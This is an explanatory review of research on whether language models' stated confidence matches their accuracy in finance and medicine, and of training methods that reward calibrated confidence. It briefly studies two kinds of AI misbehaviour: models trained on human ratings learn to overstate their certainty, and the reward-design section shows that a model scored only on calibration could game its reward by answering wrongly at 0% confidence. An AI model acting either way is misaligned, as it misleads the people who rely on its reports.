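The quiz has an answer key, so it tests knowledge of investing rather than the ability to predict prices. A model may well give the correct quiz answer that riskier investments tend to earn more over time, yet be unable to predict which shares will rise. Someone who asks a model about its financial ability could easily confuse this knowledge with skill at prediction, much as Kahneman thought financial analysts did.

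### Confidence from token probabilities

The evidence that a model's confidence tracks its accuracy is better when confidence is measured from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) asked GPT-4o whether each of 100,000 news items was positive or negative for a company's share price, and measured its confidence from the probabilities of the two answers. The model's answer matched the direction of the share's return that day 64.7% of the time in the most confident fifth of cases, compared with about 51% in the least confident fifth.

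If accuracy rises evenly between those two groups, the AUROC is only about 0.56, but even slight discrimination can be valuable in a market. The 64.7% somewhat overstates the model's ability to predict, because the news came out during trading hours and the researchers measured returns from the market's open to its close. Part of the price change may have happened before the news appeared.

Their second test avoids this problem. GPT-4o judged overnight news, and the researchers calculated the return from buying shares with good news and betting against shares with bad news when the market opened. The strategy earned 40% a year above a safe investment when it used all the predictions. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides that extra return by its volatility, was 4.24. When the strategy used only predictions with high token probabilities, the return rose to 50% and the ratio to 5.15. Trading on the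 remaining predictions lost 10% a year, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Although stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the measure from token probabilities, it did not provide the same benefit. Selecting the predictions with high stated confidence did not raise the return, and it significantly lowered the Sharpe ratio. Stated confidence also depended partly on which answer the model gave. When the researchers repeated the question for the same news item, stated confidence averaged 3.4 points higher after the model answered "positive" than after it answered "negative". These results fit the evidence from trivia questions that a model's internal signals can contain information missing from its stated confidence.

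An investor might not be able to earn such high returns in practice. They came mainly from bets against shares, and the strategy did especially well with small companies that get little press coverage and whose shares are rarely traded. Such shares are usually expensive to trade. The model may have been good at identifying news that investors had been slow to notice, which is a different skill from predicting a share's price a year ahead.

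### What overconfidence costs

Stated confidence matters most when it determines how much money to risk. The Kelly criterion is a rule for choosing the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that pays even money, the stake as a share of capital is

*f* = 2*p* − 1,

where *p* is the chance of winning. If the true chance is 55%, the right stake is 10% of capital. If a model states 75% instead, an investor who believes it will stake 50%.

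The long-run growth rate per bet is

*g* = 0.55 × ln(1 + *f*) + 0.45 × ln(1 − *f*).

*g* is about +0.005 with a stake of 10% and about −0.089 with a stake of 50%. With the larger stake, the investor wins more than half of the bets and still goes broke, because recovering from a 50% loss takes a 100% gain and a win provides only 50%.

The table shows what happens to $10,000 after 100 bets of which the investor wins 55, the expected number.

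| Stated confidence | Stake | Growth rate per bet | Final capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4% | +0.0032 | $13,800 |
| 55% (correct) | 10% | +0.0050 | $16,500 |
| 60% | 20% | −0.0001 | $9,900 |
| 65% | 30% | −0.0162 | $2,000 |
| 75% | 50% | −0.0889 | $1 |

Overstating the chance by five points eliminates all the growth. At one bet a week, it would take about 15 years to show reliably that a stated 60% was really 55%. An investor could therefore lose the whole benefit of a model's skill for years before having enough data to find out why.

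Understating the chance costs the investor much less. A model that states 52% leaves the investor with $13,800, less than the best possible result but still a profit. Many investors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount for this reason. But halving the stake doesn't make up for a stated 75%. The investor would then risk 25% of their capital on each bet and have about $5,100 left after the same 100 bets.

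### Agents that trade on their own forecasts

These losses depend on somebody acting on the stated numbers. In a simulated market, AI traders acted on theirs more consistently than human investors usually do. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) created markets in which agents running on 14 different models traded a single share for 20 rounds. The agents could also hold cash at 5% interest per round. The share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round and the market bought it back at a fixed price at the end, so it was worth 14 throughout (0.7 divided by 0.05).

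The agents forecast the share's price up to ten rounds ahead and then placed their orders. Agents that expected higher returns bought considerably more, whereas studies of human investors find only a weak link between expectations and purchases. Ouyang and Sui suggest that a model's forecast strongly influences its trading decision because the forecast becomes part of the text the model reads when it decides.

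This seems to conflict with Pal and colleagues' finding that models often bet against their own stated confidence, but the tasks differed. Pal's models saw a betting market's odds after forecasting but before betting, while these agents produced their forecasts and orders in the same response.

An agent that acts consistently on its beliefs does well only if those beliefs are sound, and these agents' forecasts were often poor. They expected recent price rises to continue, and the latest return affected their forecasts for ten rounds ahead about five times as strongly as their forecasts for the current round. In markets made up entirely of GPT-4o mini agents, the share's price was typically about 10 away from its true value of 14. DeepSeek V3 agents kept the price almost exactly at 14.

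### Market returns that look like skill

A trading agent can profit without skill by holding shares while the market rises, though developers often present such profits as evidence of skill. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tried to separate skill from market gains in a benchmark released in November 2026. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, traded 56 large US companies in 91 simulated runs. The runs covered the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026.

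For each run, Wang calculated what the agent would have earned from its exposure to the whole market and to particular types of share, such as growth companies, alone. The rest of the return is called alpha, and it should be positive if the agent is skilled at choosing shares. In 2022, the market fell by 18.6% and all six models lost less than that on average. But they had only 44% of their money in shares on an average day, so they would have lost less than the market even if they had chosen shares at random.

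These exposures made up 78% of the return in the median run, measured by the size of the return's components. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but this alone is weak evidence against skill, because a single year is so noisy that an agent would need an alpha of roughly 14% a year to reach significance. The average alpha across all the runs, −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, is stronger evidence that the agents had little or no general ability to pick shares.

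The agents' individual decisions were no more impressive. Wang compared each of 9,101 trades with the same trade in a random company from the same sector on the same day. Without skill, runs should average the 50th percentile, and the agents' runs averaged the 54th. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six ranked below the 5th. A developer could make the agents look very skilled by publishing only the seven best runs.

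A single run is also weak evidence of which model is better. Two runs of the same model that differed only in a random setting had returns 5.2 points apart on average. In 2026, the best and worst models' average returns were 8.7 points apart.

Backtests, which replay past markets, can create false evidence of skill in other ways. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. The rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched news to prices by date, which let it trade at the 4 p.m. closing price on news published that evening. With the correct publication times, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

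Agents' stated reasons for their trades were not a reliable guide either. The agents cited news for 29% of their decisions, and most models were more likely to buy shares in companies with positive news. But when Wang removed the news or gave agents headlines about the wrong companies, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash earned about as much as before. The companies were all large, so other traders had probably reacted to the news before the agents could. This may be why the results differ from those of Chen, Didisheim and Somoza, whose strategy worked best with small companies.

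The agents replied with orders instead of probabilities, so their calibration is unknown. The share of their money in stocks roughly indicates how confident they were that the market would rise. In 2020, that share was 69% when the market peaked in February and 14% when it reached its low in March. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, it was back to only 42%. If this reflects confidence, the agents were more confident before the market fell than before it recovered. All six agents traded through the same crash, so this is evidence from a single event, and none of them was among the strongest models available in late 2026.

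### A design for scoring market confidence

*FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) proposes a test that would score both skill and confidence. At 9:30 a.m., 12:30 p.m. or 3:30 p.m., a model uses only information published by that time to give the probability that a share's price will be higher at 3:55 p.m. and an 80% interval for the return. The test grades the probability with the Brier score.

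The score for the interval is its width plus ten times the distance by which the actual return falls outside it, and lower is better. If the interval runs from −2% to 2% and the return is 3%, the score is 4 + 10 × 1 = 14. An interval from −3.5% to 3.5% would have scored 7. Very wide intervals therefore score badly even if they always contain the return, and so do very narrow ones that often miss it. FinBench also compares the model's probabilities with those from three simple rules, including always answering 50% and using how often the share has recently risen.

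The design suits the problem well, but its only results come from a pilot of 33 forecasts about Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia on a single day in January 2025. Some of the reported results are also impossible. For the morning forecasts, the paper reports that between 81% and 83% of returns fell inside each model's intervals, but each model made only three such forecasts, so its figure must be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

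The pilot's Brier scores are also far too good to reflect ordinary skill. A model that is right 55% of the time and always states 55% has an expected Brier score of 0.2475, which is 1% better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. GPT-4o's morning forecasts were 58% better than that 0.25 baseline. A single day when most of the forecasts happened to be right could easily produce that result.

A full version of FinBench would need far more data. If a model's 55% forecasts come true 55% of the time, showing that they have a better Brier score than forecasts of 50% takes about 3,100 independent forecasts, or 12 years at one per trading day. Adding more companies would shorten this, but not in proportion to the number of forecasts, because share prices tend to move together.

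## Studies in medicine

A large hospital sees far more independent outcomes in a year than an investor does, because one patient's recovery is usually unrelated to another's, while share prices tend to rise and fall together. Much of the research on models' confidence in medicine uses exam questions rather than patient outcomes, because the questions are public and quick to mark. *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration. It also warns that exam scores provide little information about calibration when clinical data are incomplete or contradictory.

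### Exam questions

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, gave 12 models 655 questions from licensing exams in five medical specialties. They used each question in its original wording and two rewordings, for a total of 1,965. To state their confidence, the models divided 100% among the four possible answers. The table shows six of the 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

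| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 70% | 71% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 63% | 64% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 84% | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini | 59% | 87% | 87% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49% | 82% | 82% | 83% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46% | 76% | 74% | 76% |

Omar and colleagues tested 12 models in five medical specialties and found that less accurate models stated higher confidence (correlation −0.40, p = 0.001). The three most accurate models were underconfident, while GPT-3.5 was overconfident by 33 points. The reported p-value seems to treat the models' results in each specialty as 60 independent observations. The 12 overall averages give a correlation of about −0.43, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 17% of the time. The weaker models' higher confidence may therefore be due to chance,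 but they clearly didn't lower their confidence to match their accuracy.

The weaker models' confidence also differed less between right and wrong answers. The six most accurate models were on average 3.1 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, compared with only 0.1 points for the six least accurate. Even GPT-4o's gap of 5.4 points is of little practical use, because its ratings varied by about 15 points from question to question. Those figures imply an AUROC of about 0.60.

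*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with token probabilities for nine models on about 2,500 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, the least accurate model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o, the most accurate. The AUROC of the probability each model gave to its chosen letter ranged from 0.71 to 0.87.

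The difference between stated confidence and token probability would matter to a doctor deciding which answers to check. When the researchers split GPT-4o's answers at the level of stated confidence that best separated right from wrong, 95% of the answers above it were right, compared with 79% of those below. The best split by token probability gave 98% and 66%. They chose both splits after seeing the results, so the real benefit would be somewhat smaller. Token probabilities were less informative for small models on questions from mainland China, where Phi-3-Mini's AUROC fell to 0.56. Most chatbot users never see these probabilities, and the Claude and Gemini models did not provide them at the time.

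Newer models are better calibrated on exams. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 questions from each of 20 medical subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average expected calibration error of 0.060 and GPT-5 had 0.063, compared with 0.127 for the older GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy, 90%, but ranked fifth in calibration because it was overconfident.

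Some of these errors are noise, because the researchers calculated ECE separately for each subject. On 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that gets 90% right would have an ECE of about 0.02 if all its ratings fell into one bin, and about 0.05 if they were spread evenly over four. The best two models were therefore close to the lowest score the test could reliably detect, and a model that stated 90% for every answer could have scored as well.

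Calibration also varied by subject. The average ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that social and preventive medicine needs more interpretation and may have less clear-cut answers, but they did not control for question difficulty.

### Questions without a right answer

In *Large language models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Griot and colleagues tested models on their MetaMedQA test, which includes questions with the right answer missing from the options and questions that nobody could answer. According to the summary in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, models that did well on ordinary questions still failed to recognise these problems.

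*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test with two OpenAI models on 1,373 questions.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Missing right answers it noticed | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions it noticed | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5's stated confidence was useful, with a Brier score of 0.112, compared with 0.128 for always stating 85% (lower is better). The model distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but it failed to recognize 44% of the unanswerable questions as such. This could matter for prognosis, because a patient's records may not contain enough information to predict what will happen.

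### X-rays, scans and radiology reports

Researchers can use medical images to test whether a model's confidence falls when it has no skill. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (Haupt, Weiß and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,298 wrist X-rays from 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the right diagnosis for about 50% of the children and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 55%. An ordinary image classifier that the researchers had trained on similar X-rays was right for 82%.

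The models' confidence did not reflect this failure. Gemini's stated confidence was 90% for 99.4% of the images, and Claude's averaged 79% on both right and wrong answers. Confidence cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones when accuracy is at chance, but confidence that matched the models' skill would have been about 50%.

GPT-4o's stated confidence was lower when it was right (56%) than when it was wrong (65%), but it seems to have rated the probability of a fracture instead of its confidence in its answer. It tended to give high numbers with "yes, there is a fracture" and low numbers with "no".

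This mistake also affects the study's AUROCs, which range from 0.49 to 0.52. They measure how well the models' numbers separated fractured wrists from healthy ones, not right answers from wrong ones. To calculate them, Haupt and colleagues converted a "no" at 90% confidence into a 10% chance of a fracture. When GPT-4o answered "no" at 10%, it probably meant that a fracture was unlikely, but the conversion turned this into a 90% chance of a fracture. Correcting this would not have made GPT-4o useful, because its yes-or-no answers were no better than chance.

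Newer models did better on ultrasound cases. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean medical society's website. Human users, mainly radiologists and trainees, had a median accuracy of 59% on these cases. The researchers asked each model to state its confidence and measured its output consistency by having it answer every case 20 times. The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones.

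| Model | Accuracy, first answer | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, but its stated confidence was almost useless for telling which of its answers were right. Its answers were much more likely to vary on the cases it got wrong, so this variation was a better guide to its errors than its stated confidence. With only 94 cases, each AUROC has a margin of error of about ±0.1, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

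*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park et al., 2026) tested models on explaining diagnoses rather than making them. GPT-4o mini, Grok and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 2,000 simulated patient questions about 200 real radiology reports. Each model answered every question twice, once with personal details such as the patient's age and insurance and once without, and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. Another model graded the 12,000 answers, and its grades agreed with those of a panel of radiologists on 90.5% of a sample.

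Confidence was almost unrelated to quality, with correlations of at most 0.124. The models gave a confidence rating of 8 or higher to 129 of their 146 serious errors (88%), but they rated nearly all their answers that highly. For Claude, the published rates imply that about 97% of all answers received at least an 8, compared with 62% of its serious errors. The few answers that Claude rated lower included 10 of its 26 serious errors, so a low rating was a valuable warning, but a high one provided hardly any reassurance because almost every answer received one.

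### Constructed cases

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* provides the main evidence that even a small model's confidence in its medical answers can be informative. In that study, GPT-4.1 nano had an AUROC of 0.87, far above its 0.58 on MetaMedQA.

The difference probably comes from the cases. The researcher wrote 45 of them, each about an older person whose memory problems pointed to either Alzheimer's disease or depression. The evidence ranged from strong to evenly balanced and was clear, conflicting or incomplete. The researcher gave the model each case in three formats, and decided the right answers in advance by assigning weights to features such as poor recall or low mood.

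Unlike an ordinary exam, this design shows whether confidence follows the strength of the evidence. GPT-4.1 nano's average confidence was 85% when the evidence was strong and clear, and 64% when it was evenly balanced and incomplete. Missing information lowered its confidence by about five points. Conflicting information caused most of the errors but had almost no effect on confidence. When the evidence of Alzheimer's disease was moderate but conflicting, the model was right 44% of the time and stated 73% confidence.

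The AUROC is based on only seven wrong answers out of the 108 that the researcher could mark, and five of the seven were in that single group. Because each case appeared three times, the seven errors came from three to five different cases. If one of these errors had received higher confidence than every right answer, the AUROC would have been about 0.12 lower. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC is undefined.

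A model can also do well on this test by basing its confidence on how many clues agree. An exam question, by contrast, may look equally clear whether or not the model can answer it correctly. In prognosis, the clues may all agree and the outcome can still depend on chance. The test cases also don't describe real patients, so confidence that follows the researcher's weights may not match how often such people really have Alzheimer's disease.

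### Patients whose outcomes came later

Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) tested prognosis directly in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*. They used the records of 216 patients in a Turkish hospital who had bled around the brain from a burst artery. Such patients may lose blood supply to part of the brain in the following two weeks. GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive care specialists estimated this risk from information available on day 1, then again with information from days 3 and 5 added, without being told what happened to the patients later.

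The model ranked patients by risk about as well as the specialists did. Its AUROC, a measure of how well its estimates separated patients who developed the complication from those who did not, rose from 0.70 on day 1 to 0.75 on day 5. The specialists' scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. Much of the model's improvement disappeared when the researchers left out patients whose complication had already begun.

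The model's probabilities were also somewhat more accurate than the base rate. Of the 201 patients with a clear outcome, 30% developed the complication, so predicting 30% for every patient would have given a Brier score of 0.210. The model scored between 0.183 and 0.189, an improvement of 10 to 13%.

Ay and colleagues also asked the model how confident it was in each risk estimate. About 25% of the predictions it rated at 75% or higher were wrong, and they conclude that its confidence is unreliable. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because a well-calibrated model would also be wrong a quarter of the time when it stated 75%. If most of the ratings were around 90%, the model was clearly overconfident. Either way, 75% accuracy on its most confident predictions is not impressive, because predicting that nobody would develop the complication would have been right 70% of the time.

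When the researchers repeated the predictions three times for 20 patients, the model gave almost the same probabilities each time. Output consistency, which worked well for Gemini 3 Pro on ultrasound cases, would therefore probably have revealed few of this model's mistakes.

The results may not apply to the sickest patients. The study excluded 13 people who died or were declared brain-dead before day 5, because it required three sets of data for each patient. Even with complete records, a panel of doctors could not decide whether another 15 patients had developed the complication, so the correct answer to a prognostic question can be uncertain.

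Other studies of patient outcomes mostly measure how well models rank patients:

- *AI Based Clinical Decision-Making Tool for Neurologists in the Emergency Department* followed 250 patients for up to 230 days. A model's estimated probabilities of death had an AUROC of 0.99 for the first two days and 0.93 for the whole period. Only 24 patients died, so both figures are uncertain.
- *Comparing the performance of radiomics, nomograms, machine learning, and large language models* predicted deaths within 28 days among 599 people with severe pneumonia. ChatGPT had the highest AUROC of five models, at 0.78, but the system combined the models' estimates with a network trained on patient data.
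- *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* predicted deaths in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage. The models ranked patients moderately well, but their outputs changed substantially with the style of the prompt. It warns against treating such numbers as direct estimates of risk.

*MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can have a high AUROC even when its probabilities are very inaccurate. The researchers tested one 9-billion-parameter model on exam questions and on patient records from a US hospital, using the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers rather than confidence stated in words. The last column shows ECE after a simple correction. For the patient records, they fitted this correction to the outcomes of other patients at the same hospital.

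| Task | Accuracy or AUROC | ECE | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions with five options | 72.5% correct | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Exam questions with four options | 75.4% correct | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Death in hospital | AUROC 0.926 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Stay longer than seven days | AUROC 0.688 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Readmission within 30 days | AUROC 0.671 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The model was well calibrated on exams and very good at identifying the patients most likely to die. But it gave patients an average 31% chance of dying in hospital, when only 2.6% did. Lee and colleagues had trained the model on notes from the same collection of hospital records, which might have helped it recognise patients at risk. However, the original model also ranked patients well by risk (AUROC 0.899) and gave poorly calibrated probabilities (ECE 0.43).

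*ViSTA* (2026), a study of models that read patient data over time, suggests that a model's general preference for one answer over another can make these probabilities extreme, because nobody has fitted them to clinical outcomes or to how common those outcomes are.

For deaths, outcomes from just 50 patients reduced the ECE to about 0.03. Deaths were so rare, though, that 50 patients would include only one or two on average, and always predicting a 0% chance of death would have an ECE of 0.026. The corrected model was still much more useful than that constant prediction, because the correction didn't change how it ranked patients.

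A correction fitted to one task did not always suit another. When Lee and colleagues fitted one to exam questions and applied it to published case reports, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.07 to 0.11. A hospital would therefore need outcomes for whatever it wanted to predict. It can collect 200 in-hospital outcomes within weeks, but long-term outcomes would take years. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which also relies on cases with known outcomes to measure how uncertain a model's predictions should be.

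Stated probabilities can still be a practical way to rank patients. *TRIAGE* (2026) compared a single stated probability with the share of "yes" answers when a model predicted the same patient's outcome repeatedly. The share of "yes" answers needed about 30 predictions to outperform the single probability. The models' written reasoning usually supported one outcome instead of weighing evidence for both, which could make the stated probabilities too extreme.

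### From exam answers to prognosis

With enough medical knowledge, a model could answer every exam question correctly, but it still could not predict every death, because prognosis also depends on chance and two patients with identical records may have different outcomes. A model that has learned to state 90% confidence on exams because it is usually right therefore has no reason to be equally confident about prognosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* similarly distinguishes a surgeon's comfort with performing an operation from a prediction that complications are unlikely.

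Exam questions also don't show how common each outcome is. Question writers usually spread the right answers about evenly over the options and choose which facts to mention, so an alarming detail is often included because it bears on the answer. On a hospital ward, though, most patients with an alarming detail in their records survive.

The same test result can imply very different risks of death, depending on how many patients die overall. Suppose a result is ten times as common among patients who die as among those who survive. If an exam writer picks equal numbers of each, the chance that a patient with this result died is 10/11, or 91%. On a ward where 2.6% of patients die, the odds of death before the test are 0.026/0.974, or 0.027. The result multiplies these odds by ten, to 0.27, which is a probability of 21%. Someone who applied the exam figure on the ward would overestimate the risk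 by 70 percentage points, even if they knew exactly how much more common the result is among patients who die.

This mistake multiplies every patient's odds by the same amount, so it leaves their order unchanged. It would therefore produce what Lee and colleagues found, an excellent AUROC with probabilities that are far too high, although they did not test whether it was the cause. In this example, a hospital could fix the problem using only its overall death rate. A real model may make other mistakes, and finding them requires the outcomes of individual patients.

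### The treatment a patient did not receive

Doctors usually want a prognosis to help them choose a treatment, so they need to compare what would happen with and without that treatment. They observe only one of these outcomes for each patient, even if the hospital follows every patient for life. This is a form of the selective labels problem.

Suppose a model correctly estimates that a group of patients has a 40% risk of stroke without a drug and a 10% risk with it. Their doctors prescribe the drug to all of them, and 10% have a stroke. If the hospital scores the 40% forecast against those outcomes, the model appears to have overestimated the risk by 30 percentage points. Its Brier score is 0.18, while a forecast of 10% would have scored 0.09. A developer who trained the model on these records without accounting for the drug would teach it that such patients are at low risk. A doctor who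 believed the new forecast might then withhold the drug that lowers their risk.

Scoring only the forecast for treated patients avoids this mistake, but it doesn't test whether a model is right about the drug's effect. A second model might give a 10% risk with or without the drug, which implies that the drug is useless, and still get the same score as the first on the treated patients. Records of untreated patients could help to tell the two models apart, but doctors don't choose at random whom to treat. If they give the drug mainly to the sickest people, the treated patients may have more strokes than the untreated ones even though the drug works.

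A randomised trial solves this problem by assigning treatments at random. If the drug cuts the risk from 40% to 10%, about 30 patients in each group are enough to detect the difference four times out of five. If it cuts the risk from 12% to 10%, the trial needs about 3,800 in each group. An error of two percentage points in a model's estimate of a treatment's effect is therefore very hard to detect, even if it would matter to thousands of patients.

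Even a perfect trial could not fully check a model's confidence that a drug will help a particular person. If 40% of patients would have a stroke without the drug and 10% would have one with it, the drug must prevent a stroke in at least 30% of patients. That share could be as high as 40% if the drug also causes strokes in another 10% who would otherwise have been well. A trial measures only the two stroke rates, so it could show that a stated confidence of 80% was far too high, but not whether 32% or 38% was closer to the truth.

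When doctors act on a model's forecasts, they change the outcomes used to score those forecasts. A hospital can avoid this during a test by recording the forecasts without showing them to the doctors. It would then learn how accurate the model is under usual care, but not what would have happened to the same patients under a different treatment.

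## Experiments that train models to report confidence accurately

A developer with enough known outcomes can train a model to state better probabilities, instead of correcting them afterwards. This training can make the model more honest, by bringing its stated confidence closer to its internal state, or more accurate about itself, by bringing that state closer to its real performance.

Suppose a model internally estimates that each of its share picks has a 90% chance of beating the market. It states 90% every time, but only 52% of the picks beat the market. The model is honest but overconfident by 38 points. A developer could then train it to write "52%" after every pick without changing its internal estimate, which would make its stated confidence well calibrated but no longer honest.

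Greater honesty would help most where a model leaves useful information out of its answer, as small models often do on trivia questions. It might not help anyone choose between forecasts of news events, where Sarfati and colleagues' probe distinguished correct forecasts from incorrect ones no better than stated confidence did.

Researchers often treat the two aims as one. For example, *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) judges a model's honesty by whether its confidence matches its ability, usually measured by how often it answers correctly. This definition would classify the honest model in the example above as dishonest.

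A better way to test whether honesty improves self-knowledge would be to train a model to be honest in general, for example to admit mistakes and not mislead users, and then measure its calibration on unrelated questions. Such studies seem to be very rare, if any exist. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments that directly train models to report confidence accurately.

### What training on human ratings did

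Chatbot developers have long used human ratings in training. People compare replies, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Two papers from 2024 help explain why this made chatbots of the time overconfident.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models trained on human ratings used more phrases expressing certainty than doubt, while models without this training did the opposite. The human raters tended to reject replies that expressed doubt. They did not favor expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in the replies they rejected. A reward model also gave its highest scores to plain statements, which contain neither kind of phrase. A chatbot could therefore learn to leave out its doubts even if raters do not prefer expressions of certainty.

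*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached a high or a low confidence score to the same reply and found that every reward model it tested tended to prefer the high score, some more strongly than others. A chatbot trained to score well with such a reward model would learn to state high confidence even when its answer was wrong. This could explain why chatbots report such high confidence scores, which right-or-wrong grading does not explain.

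Developers have since replaced the models in both papers, and may have corrected their reward models too.

### Rewarding the right probability

A developer can also reward accurate confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues subtracted a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

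*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)².

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer's true chance of being correct is *p*, the expected reward is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Its average reward is then *p*², which is 0.64 for an answer with an 80% chance of being correct and 0.16 for one with a 40% chance, so the model still gains by finding a better answer.

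The reward for being correct is essential because a model rewarded only for calibration could give an obviously wrong answer to every question, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty. The table compares this strategy with an honest attempt at a question that the model has a 30% chance of getting right.

| Reward | Honest attempt, stating 30% | Deliberately wrong answer, stating 0% |
|---|---|---|
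| Correctness only | 0.30 | 0 |
| Confidence penalty only | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness minus the penalty | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the penalty | −0.12 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to recognise that it lacked information. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

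| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Rewarded for confidence too | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward almost eliminated miscalibration on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, it halved the calibration error, while the usual reward increased it. Most of the benefit came from the reward, since just telling the model trained for correctness to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

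An ECE of 0.21 is still high. On the other sets, the model had a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 it would have had by always stating 56% confidence. A model that Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics with the same reward did worse outside mathematics. Its Brier score there was 0.28, and it would have had a better score, 0.25, by always stating 50%.

### Testing other rewards

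Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the same reward from a different starting point, Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state a confidence threshold in each question and penalise wrong answers based on that threshold. When they trained a model on randomly chosen thresholds, it hardly adjusted to them and declined too many questions even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

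They then had the model state its confidence, *q*, instead, and averaged a rescaled version of the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 100%. A correct answer then earns 2*q* − *q*² and a wrong one earns −*q*², as in Damani and colleagues' formula. A cautious user who ignores answers below 90% and one willing to act on 60% can therefore both use the same stated confidence.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on mathematics, then tested it on 100 very hard mathematics problems and on SimpleQA's short factual questions. Calibration error in the table is a smoothed version of ECE.

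| Model | Mathematics: calibration error | Mathematics: AUROC | Facts: calibration error | Facts: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

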